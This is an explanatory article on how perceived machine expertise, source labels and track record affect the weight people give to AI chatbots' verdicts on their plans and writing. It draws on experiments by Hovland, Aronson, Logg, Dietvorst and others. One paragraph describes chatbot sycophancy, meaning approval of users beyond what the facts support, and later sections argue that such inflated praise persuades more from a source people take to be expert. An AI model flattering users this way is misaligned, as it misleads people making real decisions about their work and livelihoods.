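# How perceived machine expertise affects the weight people give to AI judgments of their ideas

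## How the weight of a verdict is measured

People can now ask an AI chatbot whether their essay, business plan or theory is any good, and get a quick and usually well-written answer. For some seventy-five years, psychologists and communication researchers have studied why the same words carry more weight from one source than from another. Their methods can also be used to study how much a chatbot's answer influences the person who asked.

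Suppose a woman plans to open a bicycle repair shop and shows the plan to a friend and to a chatbot. Both call it excellent. The friend's opinion pleases her, while the chatbot's makes her think about quitting her job. These reactions alone do not show whether she gave the chatbot too much weight. She should give its opinion more weight than her friend's if it is the better judge of business plans, but hardly any if it praises nearly every plan. To show that she gave it too much, we need a measure of how much its verdict changed her mind and a standard for how much it should have.

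### Credibility and the machine heuristic

Source credibility is how expert and how trustworthy an audience believes the source of a message to be. An expert source is able to give a correct answer, and a trustworthy source is willing to give the answer it believes is correct. A source can have one quality without the other. A friend who has run a shop may know the trade but soften the verdict out of kindness, while a stranger may be frank but know nothing about the trade. Perceived machine expertise is a person's belief that an AI system knows a subject well, and people can overestimate or underestimate what the system knows.

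In a classic Yale study, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave history students four short articles on current controversies and varied only the name at the end of each. One article, on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, was attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* in others. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, in what looked like an unrelated survey, and again right after. Net change was the percentage of cases in which opinion moved towards an article's position minus the percentage in which it moved away. It was 23.0% for the trusted sources and 6.6% for the distrusted ones, although the students learned about the same amount from both, answering 84.0% and 81.5% of the factual questions correctly.

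The names also affected how students judged the reasoning. Among those who already agreed with an article, 71.7% thought the facts justified its conclusion when a trusted source had signed it, compared with 51.2% when a distrusted one had. The initial scepticism faded over the following month, as students came to separate the content from its source. The effect of a source measured minutes after a verdict may therefore differ from its effect weeks later, when the person acts on the verdict.

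Oppenheimer and *Pravda* differed in both expertise and trustworthiness, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of research, found that credible sources generally persuade more, but that high credibility is a liability under certain conditions.

The best-known idea about machine credibility is the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut that a machine's output is accurate and objective because a machine produced it. It goes back to *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008), an account of how features of digital media trigger quick judgments of credibility. Sundar drew on an experiment in which people read identical online news stories and were told that news editors, other users, the computer or they themselves had selected the stories. Readers rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer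 had chosen them than when they thought editors had, though they liked the stories best when they thought other users had. Sundar explained the computer's advantage over editors by arguing that people expect a machine to select without ideological bias, but the ratings alone do not show what readers were thinking.

In this original form, the machine heuristic concerns objectivity, which is closer to trustworthiness than to expertise. A chatbot's verdict on a business plan may also trigger other mental shortcuts. Sundar describes an expertise heuristic, where people accept a statement because an expert made it, and a length heuristic, where they assume a long message is a strong one. A chatbot that replies with six confident paragraphs offers cues for all three. But it also converses like a person, and Sundar expected a humanlike appearance to weaken the machine heuristic.

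People differ in whether they hold the machine heuristic. In Sundar and Jinyoung Kim's *Machine Heuristic* (2019), 160 people booked airline tickets through an online agent. They were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. According to Penn State, Sundar's university, the kind of agent made no difference to people who did not believe in the heuristic. Others hold a contrary rule, that machines cannot make nuanced or subjective judgments. Someone who asks a chatbot about a poem might apply either rule.

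### First judgment, advice, second judgment

To measure how far a verdict moves someone, psychologists use the judge-advisor experiment. The "judge" is the person who receives the advice. This person first makes a judgment alone, then sees the adviser's judgment, and then gives a second judgment, which may or may not differ from the first. Researchers often pay for accuracy in the second judgment, so that participants have a reason to report what they really think. From the three numbers comes the weight of advice:

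weight of advice = (second judgment − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment)

The weight is the distance a person moves toward the advice, divided by the distance between their initial rating and the advice. It is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it fully. Suppose the woman with the bicycle shop rates her plan at 50 out of 100 and then hears a rating of 90, which is 40 points higher. If that rating comes from the chatbot and she revises hers to 68, she has moved 18 of the 40 points, a weight of 0.45. If the same rating comes from the friend and she revises hers to 62, she has moved 12 points, a weight of 0.30.

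This measure tends to be higher when the adviser seems better qualified. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. The average weight was 0.32 for advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 0.37 for those with a neutral description and 0.48 for those who sounded well qualified. Of the features they examined, including the age, gender and culture of the people advised, only the adviser's perceived quality independently predicted the overall weight.

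An average weight can mislead about how people use verdicts on their ideas. A person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3 without ever having compromised (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*). The formula can also give values above 1, when people overshoot the advice, or below 0, when they move away from it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, followed a common practice and counted such values as 1 or 0.

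If the woman already rates her plan at 90 and the chatbot agrees, the distance between their ratings is zero and the formula is undefined, though the chatbot's agreement may be what makes her resign. A rise in confidence can show that advice had an influence even when the estimate did not change. In an experiment on guessing a person's weight from a photograph, Logg and colleagues measured confidence by asking participants, before and after the advice, how likely their estimate was to fall within ten pounds of the truth.

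### How much weight a verdict deserves

Whether a weight of 0.45 is high or low depends on how good the adviser is. In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze (2015) worked out the standard for a simple case. The adviser and the person advised estimate the same true value, neither systematically guesses too high or too low, and their errors are independent of each other. The size of each person's errors is measured by their variance, which is the average of the squared errors.

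Give the advice a weight of w, which leaves 1 − w for one's own judgment. The variance of the combined judgment is then

(1 − w)² × own variance + w² × adviser's variance

and it is smallest when

w = own variance ÷ (own variance + adviser's variance).

The less accurate a person is compared with the adviser, the more weight the advice deserves. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. Suppose the errors in the woman's ratings of business plans have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the errors in the chatbot's have one of 10. The variances are then 400 and 100, so the best weight for the chatbot's rating is 400 ÷ (400 + 100), or 0.8. The table shows the results of the variance formula for several weights she might give.

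| Weight on the chatbot | Her final rating | Typical error of that rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20.0 |
| 0.30 | 62 | 14.3 |
| 0.45 | 68 | 11.9 |
| 0.50 | 70 | 11.2 |
| 0.80 | 82 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 90 | 10.0 |

On these figures, a woman who moves to 68 has given the chatbot too little weight, as people usually do with advice. Heavy reliance on a machine is therefore not a mistake in itself. Even adopting the chatbot's verdict outright gives a typical error of 10, which is lower than in all but one of the other rows. If the friend is about as good a judge as she is, the friend's opinion should have had a weight of 0.5 but got 0.30, so she underweighted both advisers, though she gave the chatbot more weight than the friend.

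The same arithmetic shows how trusting the chatbot too much can make her ratings worse. If the figures are swapped, so that her own ratings miss by 10 and the chatbot's by 20, but she still gives it a weight of 0.8 because she takes it for an expert, her typical error rises from 10 to about 16. Bednarik and Schultze examined such misjudgments of ability in general and found that weighting by perceived ability still works well when the gap between two judges is large and the person has a rough idea of its size. When the gap is small or hard to see, averaging the two judgments equally is safer.

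The formula assumes that the adviser is unbiased and that its errors are independent of the user's, and both assumptions are doubtful when a chatbot judges someone's own idea. AI systems tend towards sycophancy, which means approving of the user more than the facts support. If the chatbot's ratings run 20 points too high on average, the square of that bias must be added to the adviser's variance, and the deserved weight falls from 0.8 to 400 ÷ (400 + 100 + 400), about 0.44. That would make the move to 68 almost exactly right. If she knew the size of the bias, she could subtract it and go back to 0.8, but few users can know it. The chatbot may also repeat her errors if it learns about the plan only from her own hopeful description, and shared errors do not cancel out when she combines the two judgments.

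Verdicts on ideas are also harder to check against a true value than estimates of quantities are. A person in a photograph has a definite weight, so researchers can score every guess. A business plan has an outcome, but it may take years to arrive and depends partly on luck. For a poem, the nearest substitute is agreement among many qualified readers. Experiments on advice have mostly used quantities with a known answer for this reason, so applying their results to verdicts on ideas requires an inference.

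### Label, message and track record

If the woman changes her opinion more in response to the chatbot than to the friend, it may be because of what she believes about chatbots, because the chatbot made a better case, or because it was right about her earlier plans. Only the first is an effect of the label, and each explanation needs a different experiment to test it.

A label effect is the difference that the stated source of a message makes when the message itself stays the same. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning people to see the same advice attributed to different sources. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked people to estimate the number of people in a photograph and then showed them another estimate. Some read that it came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images", others that it was the average guess of 5,000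 people. Any difference in how far the groups moved their estimates must come from the label, but not necessarily from the word "algorithm", because training on 5,000 images is also a claim to competence. A label can also reduce a machine's influence. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* describes earlier work in which people adjusted less towards the same information when they believed it was statistical than when they believed it was human.

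A message effect is the difference made by the text itself, including its arguments, length and fluency. Researchers measure it by varying the text while keeping the label fixed. Comparing a chatbot's verdict with a friend's changes both at once. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could show each verdict to some people under its true label and to others under the false one. If the chatbot's text changes people's opinions just as much under the friend's name, the label has added nothing. Participants must also believe the label, which researchers cannot take for granted.

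Track record is what a person has seen of an adviser's past accuracy. An experiment on it has to reveal the right answers and vary how often the adviser was right, while keeping the label and style of the advice the same. Love and colleagues gave such feedback in a task where 89 people judged the proportions of two colours in a pattern. After every round, the screen showed the true proportion next to the person's two estimates and the machine's recommendation, so that people could learn how far to trust each. In their third experiment, Bogert and colleagues varied the quality of the advice itself, which is slightly different from track record, with half the figures correct and half double the true number. That design can show whether people notice bad advice, and whether they forgive it more readily under one label than another.

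Outside the laboratory, someone who asks a chatbot about a new idea seldom has a useful record of its past judgments. Its verdict on last year's plan, for example, may never have been tested. People therefore have to rely more on the chatbot's label and message, which is a reason to study both closely but not evidence that either has a strong effect. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* found that the weight people give to advice depends on both their confidence in their first judgment and their trust in the advice. A beginner who follows a chatbot closely may think highly of the machine or poorly of their own judgment, and researchers can't tell which from the weight alone.

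### Stated trust and actual movement

Asking people how much they trust a chatbot is simpler than measuring how much weight they give its verdicts, but it is a poor substitute, because people can think an adviser is more likely to be right than they are and still follow their own hunch. Love and colleagues cite several studies in which stated trust and behaviour diverged, one of which called the pattern the "trust reliance paradox".

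People can rate one source of advice much more highly than another without a detectable difference in what they then do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision online with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with no one. Those who had talked to ChatGPT rated their adviser as much more trustworthy, and the advice as much more convincing, than those who had talked to a person. Both differences were about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. But the ChatGPT group gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and these differences could be due to chance.

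The high ratings did not carry over into the donations, but people may still have given the two advisers different weight. When advisers suggested a sum, it averaged £36.70 from ChatGPT and £35.90 from the humans, only about £8 to £11 more than people in the two groups went on to give. With a gap that small, even a real difference in weight would hardly change the final amounts. The high ratings are also hard to attribute to the label, because ChatGPT wrote 525 words per conversation while the human advisers wrote 64.5, and only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they had been talking to a human.

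## The same verdict on a poem from a famous critic or a student

In *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963) tested how far a critic's name could change a reader's opinion of a poem. They asked college women to rank stanzas from obscure modern poems. Each woman then read an essay with a more favorable assessment of a stanza she had ranked near the bottom, and ranked the stanzas again. Some essays were attributed to T. S. Eliot, then perhaps the most famous poet and critic in the English-speaking world, and others to an unknown student at a teachers' college. The assessment was a little, a good deal or very much more favorable than the reader's own.

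When the essay was attributed to Eliot, readers changed their rankings more the further its verdict was from their own. With the student's name on it, they changed them more as the disagreement grew from small to moderate, but less when it became large. The name therefore made the most difference when the disagreement was largest.

Aronson and colleagues started from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people try to reduce the discomfort they feel when two of their beliefs clash. Here the clash is between "this stanza is poor" and "a good judge thinks this stanza is excellent". A reader can resolve it by thinking better of the stanza or worse of the judge. Few undergraduates could persuade themselves that Eliot knew nothing about poetry, so they moved towards his view. The student was easy to dismiss, and more so as her praise grew more extreme.

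The same pattern could arise without any discomfort, because an extreme verdict is evidence about the judge as well as the poem. A sensible reader lowers her opinion of a stranger who calls a clumsy stanza a masterpiece, but she has good reason to wonder what she missed if the praise comes from Eliot.

### How extreme an expert can be

Eliot's influence was still growing at the largest disagreement in the experiment, which leaves open whether an even larger one would reduce an expert's influence. Bochner and Insko (1966) tested a wider range. Their participants read an essay that recommended anywhere from eight hours of sleep a night to none. Some believed the writer was a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, and others believed he was the director of a YMCA. The director changed opinions most when he recommended three hours. The laureate's influence peaked at one hour and fell only when he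 recommended no sleep.

Both experiments suggest that an expert can take a position further from people's own before they stop moving towards it. How far people move is the distance between the verdict and their own opinion, multiplied by the weight they give the verdict (the "weight of advice"). As a verdict becomes more extreme, the distance grows but the weight tends to fall. Movement peaks when the weight starts to fall proportionally faster than the distance grows, and for an expert this happens at a more extreme verdict.

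Suppose the woman with the bicycle repair shop this time rates her plan at 40 out of 100. She gives a weight of 0.6 to any adviser who almost agrees with her, and the weight falls steadily as the disagreement grows. For her friend, it reaches zero when their ratings differ by 60 points. For the chatbot, which she takes to be an expert, it would reach zero only at a difference of 120. These figures are invented, but they produce curves like those the experiments found.

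| Rating she hears | Distance from her own | Points she moves for the friend | Points she moves for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 15 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| 70 | 30 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| 85 | 45 | 6.8 | 16.9 |
| 100 | 60 | 0 | 18.0 |

The friend influences her most with moderate praise and not at all with a perfect score. The chatbot's perfect score changes her opinion more than any other rating, even though its weight has dropped to 0.3 by then. Opinion can therefore change a lot even when the weight of advice is low.

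Extravagant praise should thus be more dangerous from a source that people take to be expert. Listeners partly discount an ordinary adviser's exaggeration, but they discount a presumed expert's later or not at all. If users see a chatbot as something like Eliot, calling a mediocre plan "brilliant" will raise their opinion of the plan more than calling it "promising", but if they see the chatbot as more like the student, "promising" will raise it more. The prediction therefore depends on how expert users believe the chatbot to be, and neither experiment provides evidence on that.

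There are other reasons for caution. The women were judging strangers' poems, and a poet who hopes her own stanza is a masterpiece may believe that praise even without Eliot's name attached. If someone already rates a plan at 90, even the highest praise will be close to their own rating. The curves also do not appear in every experiment. In at least one later study, people moved a constant fraction of the distance towards a message's position, whoever its source was.

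### The average effect and how it fades

The effect of a name varies a good deal between topics, and poetry and sleep are only two of them. In Hovland and Weiss's Yale experiment, an article on atomic submarines produced a net opinion change of 36 percentage points under Oppenheimer's name and none under *Pravda*'s. For an article on the future of cinemas, a film-gossip columnist's name produced slightly more change than *Fortune* magazine's (16.7 points against 12.9).

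Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give a better idea of the usual size of the effect. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 datasets from 4,502 people. Right after a message, people who had heard it from a credible source agreed with it more, by 0.35 standard deviations, than people who had heard it from a source without credibility. This modest effect accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's opinions. It covers credibility in general, including trustworthiness. It also comes only from experiments in which participants did find the credible source more credible, so a label that people disbelieve or ignore should have less effect.

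Wilson and Sherrell (1993), in *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, reported a much larger figure for expertise alone. The difference between an expert and a non-expert explained 16% of the variation on average, compared with 9% for all kinds of source manipulation together. Expertise may well be the most influential characteristic of a source. But the 9% is an average of only the studies that reported significant findings, so it is too high because it leaves out experiments in which the source made no difference. If the 16% was calculated the same way, it is too high as well. The true effect of expertise probably lies between 3% and 16%.

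The effect also shrinks with time. In Kumkale and colleagues' pooled data, it fell from 0.35 to 0.21 standard deviations by the second measurement, about two weeks later on average. In the Yale experiment, it disappeared within four weeks, as the net change fell to 12.3 points for trusted sources and rose to 14.0 for distrusted ones. The students had separated the content from its source rather than simply forgotten who wrote it, since they could still name about six in ten of the sources.

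The delayed rise in the influence of a distrusted source is called the sleeper effect. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, found that it was stronger when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned of the source's low credibility only after reading. The Yale booklets met the timing condition because the source's name came at the end of each article. Someone who types a question to a chatbot knows the source from the start, so praise that she dismisses as machine flattery is less likely to influence her later. A delayed effect should be more likely when someone reads a glowing review and only afterwards learns that an AI wrote it.

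Time helps the reader when the source is a trusted one. A month after the chatbot's verdict, the bicycle-shop owner may be relying mostly on what she remembers of its arguments, but this will help her only if she has not yet quit her job.

### When the outcome affects the reader

None of the women had a personal stake in whether a stanza was good. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested whether a source still matters when people do have a stake. They played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recorded argument that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Half believed the university might introduce the exam the following year, when it could affect them, and the other half believed any change was ten years away.

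The researchers also varied the source of the message and the strength of its arguments. Some students heard that the recording was based on a report by a local high school class, and others that the report came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor. The same man read every version. Each recording made eight arguments, either all strong or all weak. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities, and one weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken an exam like this and now had a prestigious academic job.

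The table gives the students' average attitude to the exam in standardised units. Students who heard no recording scored −0.18.

| Recording | Exam possible next year | Exam ten years away |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, Carnegie Commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

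The Commission could persuade students with weak arguments when the exam was ten years away, but not when they might have to take it themselves. In the first case, replacing the high-school class with the Commission raised attitudes by 0.7 units on average, and replacing weak arguments with strong ones raised them by about 0.3. In the second, the expert source raised attitudes by only 0.1 and the strong arguments by 1.1.

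The eight groups had only about 18 students each, and the result for expertise was only just statistically significant. But Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had found a similar pattern when varying how likeable the source was rather than how expert. People who expected to discuss the topic later were swayed by whether they read six arguments or two, but not by how likeable the writer was.

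Petty and colleagues complicated Chaiken's result by pointing out that people can notice that a message contains many arguments without thinking about any of them. The number of arguments may therefore work as a shortcut, like the length heuristic. A reader who takes a chatbot's long answer seriously may be responding mostly to how many reasons it gives, even if she feels she is weighing them.

The quality of the arguments also affected how qualified the students thought the source was. On an 11-point scale, they rated the speaker's qualifications at 6.8 when the report came from the Commission and 5.7 when it came from the high-school class. Argument quality made a bigger difference, with ratings of 7.6 for strong arguments and 4.9 for weak ones. If the same holds for chatbots, a user with no particular opinion of the machine may come to see it as an expert because its answer is good, or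 because the answer seems good to a user who cannot judge it.

### Caring about an idea without being able to judge it

An adviser's reputation may still matter when people ask about their own ideas, even though those ideas are personal to them. Petty and colleagues thought that paying close attention to arguments requires ability as well as motivation, and their students had both. Anyone can see that one friend's successful career is a poor reason to impose an exam on a whole university. It is much harder for a first-time shop owner to tell whether a town can support another repair shop, or for an amateur physicist to tell whether a derivation is sound. Such people may read every line of a verdict and still have to judge it by who wrote it, how long it is and how sure it sounds.

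Results from Kumkale and colleagues help show when this is likely. Credibility had its largest effect, 0.75 standard deviations, on people who knew little about the topic and had no prior opinion of it. The effect was 0.46 for people who knew a lot but had not yet formed an opinion. Among people who already had an opinion, it was 0.33 for those with limited knowledge and 0.24 for those with extensive knowledge, a difference that could be due to chance. People who already have an opinion seem to be less influenced by a source's reputation, even when they know little about the topic.

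Someone who has spent a year on a business plan already has an opinion of it, so these figures suggest that an adviser's standing should make only a small to moderate difference to her, however little she knows about business. A person who had an idea this morning in an unfamiliar field is closer to the group with the largest effect. A chatbot's supposed expertise would therefore matter most in the first conversation about a new idea. This is an inference, because the pooled experiments dealt with public issues and products, not people's own work. The largest effect also fell to 0.35 by the second measurement.

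Caring about an idea is also different from caring about an exam. In a 1989 meta-analysis, Johnson and Eagly argued that researchers in different traditions had defined involvement differently. The Missouri students had a practical interest in the outcome but no reason to be proud of the proposal. The owner of an idea usually has a practical interest in it and is also proud of it, and her pride gives her a reason to prefer one answer.

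Even a purely practical interest in a topic does not guarantee that people will judge arguments about it fairly. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* called earlier results on this question "somewhat unstable", and found some support for the view that such an interest makes people even-handed only when they have few existing ideas about the topic. If so, the people best able to resist a chatbot's reputation, because they already have firm opinions, may also judge its arguments least fairly.

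### A business idea and a successful entrepreneur

A recent pair of experiments more closely resembles the bicycle shop example. In *Opportunity confidence and idea revision* (2026), 400 people read about a proposed fresh-food delivery service and were asked to imagine that acquaintances wanted their opinion of it. They rated their confidence in the idea on a 100-point scale, then learned what someone else thought of it. This assessor was either a successful entrepreneur whom others deferred to or a person with no standing in business. The assessor either liked the idea and expected it to make money or was very sceptical and expected it to fail. Participants then rated the idea again.

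On average, people who heard the favourable opinion were about 12 points more confident afterwards than those who heard the unfavourable one. The assessor's prestige widened this gap by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 20.5). If the groups were of equal size, the gap was about 5 points for the low-prestige assessor and about 19 for the successful entrepreneur. The 5-point gap could be due to chance.

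The assessor gave no reasons, so participants could go only by the verdict and who gave it. Those conditions are close to ideal for a source effect. A chatbot nearly always gives reasons, so its reputation should matter less, at least among users who can judge those reasons.

Participants could also rewrite the description of the business, and the researchers measured how much the wording changed. Those with less confidence in the idea changed more. In a second experiment, 200 people all heard the successful entrepreneur's unfavourable opinion and then wrote three arguments either for or against the idea. Those who argued for it ended up about 9 points more confident than those who argued against it, and again the less confident people revised more. Praise from a prestigious source may therefore do harm even when nobody quits a job over it, because people who think an idea is already good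 do less to improve it. However, the researchers measured only how much people rewrote, not whether the idea got better.

Participants were judging an idea that was not theirs. The researchers chose this partly on ethical grounds, since giving real entrepreneurs random verdicts on their own businesses could do harm. Owners may react differently, especially to criticism. *The Pivot*, a field study of company founders, describes how people can resist feedback on creative ideas that they see as part of who they are. Research publicised by NC State (2026) found that the wish to prove doubters wrong can drive entrepreneurs to persist with their ventures. A famous investor's scorn might therefore make a bystander doubt a plan but make its owner more committed to it. Owners have no similar motive to resist praise, so the prestige effect found in these experiments may extend to them more readily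 for praise than for criticism.

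## The same estimate labelled as an algorithm's or as other people's

Unlike Oppenheimer, Eliot and the successful entrepreneur, an algorithm usually has no personal reputation, but people hold beliefs about algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues measured how much those beliefs affect the weight people give to advice. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed how much a man weighed from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and guessed again. Some read that the estimate was the average from participants in a past experiment, while others read that an algorithm had calculated it from the estimates of participants in a past study.

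The average weight of advice was 0.30 when the estimate was labelled as other people's and 0.45 when it was labelled as an algorithm's, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. At those weights, someone who first guessed 183 pounds would lower their guess to 177 after seeing other people's estimate and to 174 after seeing an algorithm's. People's confidence that they were within ten pounds also rose more after the algorithm's estimate (from 71% to 80%) than after the other participants' estimate (from 71% to 75%).

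### An average under two names

Both descriptions were true, because 163 pounds was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study, and averaging is one of the simplest algorithms. Many studies compare a real algorithm with a real expert, such as a doctor, so people who prefer one may have noticed that it gives better advice. Here both labels described the same number, produced by the same method, so the extra 0.15 came from the wording alone.

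Someone who reads that an algorithm "ran calculations" may reasonably suppose that it did something more sophisticated than averaging. When the researchers asked 226 people what an algorithm is, the most common kind of answer, given by 42%, mentioned mathematics, equations or calculation. The label probably suggested skill at calculation, which is useful for estimating a man's weight but less obviously useful for judging an essay.

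The man actually weighed 164 pounds, so the people who moved further towards the advice also gave more accurate answers. If the estimate had been bad, the same label would have made their answers less accurate.

The effect also appeared in tasks that seem less suited to calculation. In one, people forecast where ten songs would rank on the *Billboard* Hot 100. In another, they read a description of a stranger and predicted how attractive and funny that person would find a possible date, and how much they would enjoy dinner together. In both tasks, the advice was again an average of other people's answers.

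| What people estimated | Participants | Human source named | Weight, human label | Weight, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | Participants in a past experiment | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Song rankings | 215 | 275 other participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| A stranger's romantic interest | 286 | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The same man's weight | 102 | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

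In the experiment in the last row, another 52 people chose which adviser to hear from. Thirty-nine chose the algorithm and 13 chose the other participant, so the preference for the algorithm also appeared when people saw both options.

These results may not apply to poems and essays, even though songs and romance are also matters of taste. The participants were predicting other people's tastes, not judging whether a song was good or whether they would enjoy the date themselves. A person can believe that a machine predicts people's tastes well without believing that it has taste of its own.

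The human advisers in all these experiments were ordinary participants, comparable to the unknown student in the poetry experiment rather than to Eliot. Logg and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer a human expert to an algorithm, and that this preference may be stronger than any appreciation of algorithms.

### Too little weight for both

Even the higher weights in the table are low for such good advice. According to Logg and colleagues, people typically move 30 to 35% of the way towards another person's judgment, although moving halfway towards that of a randomly chosen adviser would make them more accurate. Researchers have attributed this general discounting of advice to egocentrism and overconfidence.

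To measure how far people fall short of the ideal weight for each kind of adviser, the team ran another visual estimation task with 671 people. Some received the guess of one person, picked at random from 314 past participants. Others received the output of an algorithm based on all 314 guesses. Participants gave the single person's advice a weight of 0.24, when the ideal was 0.5. They gave the algorithm's advice 0.34, when the ideal under the standard formula would be 314/315, provided that the past participants did not all tend to guess too high or too low. The algorithm's ideal weight is so high because averaging 314 independent guesses cancels out nearly all of their individual errors.

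People gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but they also underused it more, with a shortfall of 0.66 compared with 0.26 for the person. An experiment can therefore show algorithm appreciation without showing overreliance on algorithms.

Their third experiment varied whether the alternative to an algorithm's estimate was the participant's own or another participant's. The task was to estimate a US state's rank by number of departing airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Before making any estimate, 403 people chose which answer would decide their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Their confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both cases (3.8 on a five-point scale), but they had more confidence in themselves (2.9) than in another participant (2.5).

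So most people still preferred the algorithm to their own judgment, at least for a dry question about air travel that they had not yet tried to answer. The researchers had also presented the algorithm as expert, describing it as a sophisticated model developed by experienced transportation analysts. Fewer people might have chosen it if it had been called only an "algorithm".

Experience in the field reduced the effect further. In the fourth experiment, 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals estimated the man's weight. They also estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the year ended, and that Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by the following July. The public again gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's.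 The professionals gave little weight to advice, whatever its label.

This made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. With advice from people, the two groups forecast about equally well. With advice from an algorithm, the public forecast better than the professionals because the public used the advice more. The result rests on only three events, and the advice on one of them was poor. It put the chance of sanctions at 12%, and the sanctions came three days before the deadline. The professionals also differed from the public in other ways, as 67 of the 70 were men and they were older on average. But a similar pattern seems likely when people ask AI about their own ideas. Someone who has run shops for twenty years may dismiss a chatbot's sound criticism of a plan, while a beginner would revise the plan in response.

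### Harder questions

If people rely on a machine because they doubt themselves, the label should matter more as questions get harder. Bogert and colleagues tested this in their three photograph experiments, in which about 1,500 people received advice labelled as an algorithm's or as a crowd's average guess. As the researchers intended, people were slower, less accurate and less confident on the harder photographs.

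In the first experiment, where the advice was always the correct number, the algorithm label raised the weight of advice by about 0.11. In the second, each person saw both labels, and the average effect was 0.07. The label's effect grew by 0.035 to 0.038 on hard photographs in all three experiments. The label made no detectable difference on easy photographs in the second experiment.

Difficulty had a much larger effect on how much people used advice in general. In the first experiment, people gave advice 0.15 more weight on the hard photographs than on the easy ones, averaged over both labels. The increase was only slightly larger for advice labelled as an algorithm's, and it is uncertain whether that difference holds for other tasks. Logg and colleagues found no link between how hard people thought the weight-estimation task was and how much they relied on the algorithm, and Bogert and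 colleagues cite another experiment in which people relied on algorithms less as the task became harder.

In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. People at least partly noticed, giving bad advice about 0.11 less weight than good advice when it was labelled as the crowd's, and more than 0.14 less when it was labelled as the algorithm's. This extra reduction for the algorithm was smaller than the advantage its label gave it, so people would still, on average, have moved further towards bad advice if it was labelled as the algorithm's.

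In the first experiment, people who received the algorithm's advice also became more confident in their own initial guesses than those who received the crowd's, and spent less time on them. Neither difference was present on the first photograph, before they had received any advice. The difference in time was only just statistically significant. The lost effort did little harm because the advice was always right. But people who repeatedly consult a less reliable algorithm would have less to check its advice against if they put less thought into their own first guesses.

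### When people see an algorithm err

Researchers in the field did not expect algorithm appreciation. Logg and colleagues showed 119 of them the materials from the matchmaking experiment and offered them a better chance of winning $100 if they predicted the results accurately. On average, they predicted that people would give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but people had given the algorithm's advice 0.11 more weight.

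The best-known evidence for the researchers' view comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with about 2,400 people. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read the test scores, work experience and other details of real past applicants, and predicted the percentile each had later achieved among their classmates. A statistical model built from the same kinds of information also made predictions.

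Most participants began with a practice round of 15 applicants and learned the true result after each one. Some saw only their own predictions, some saw only the model's, and some saw both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then had to choose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for ten new applicants. They were paid a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

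Relying on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own predictions. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same happened when the alternative was another participant's predictions, so pride in one's own judgment cannot fully explain the result.

This also happened in the airline task, where the model's advantage was much larger. Its estimates of a state's rank were off by about four places on average, compared with about eight for people's estimates. In the largest study, among participants who thought the model would get more ranks exactly right than they would, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

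Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of predictions, and the model did better for 610 of them. Even these 610 were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference could be due to chance in one of the four studies that allow the comparison.

People were right to lose some confidence in the model. In the first study, the control group expected 47% of the model's predictions to fall within five percentiles of the truth. Judging by the bonuses, about 18% did. People who had seen only the model's results estimated 28%, which was still too high but much closer. Those who had seen the model's results and their own estimated 37% for the model and 32% for themselves, but only about 14% of their own predictions were that close. They learned too little from their own errors, which were larger than the model's.

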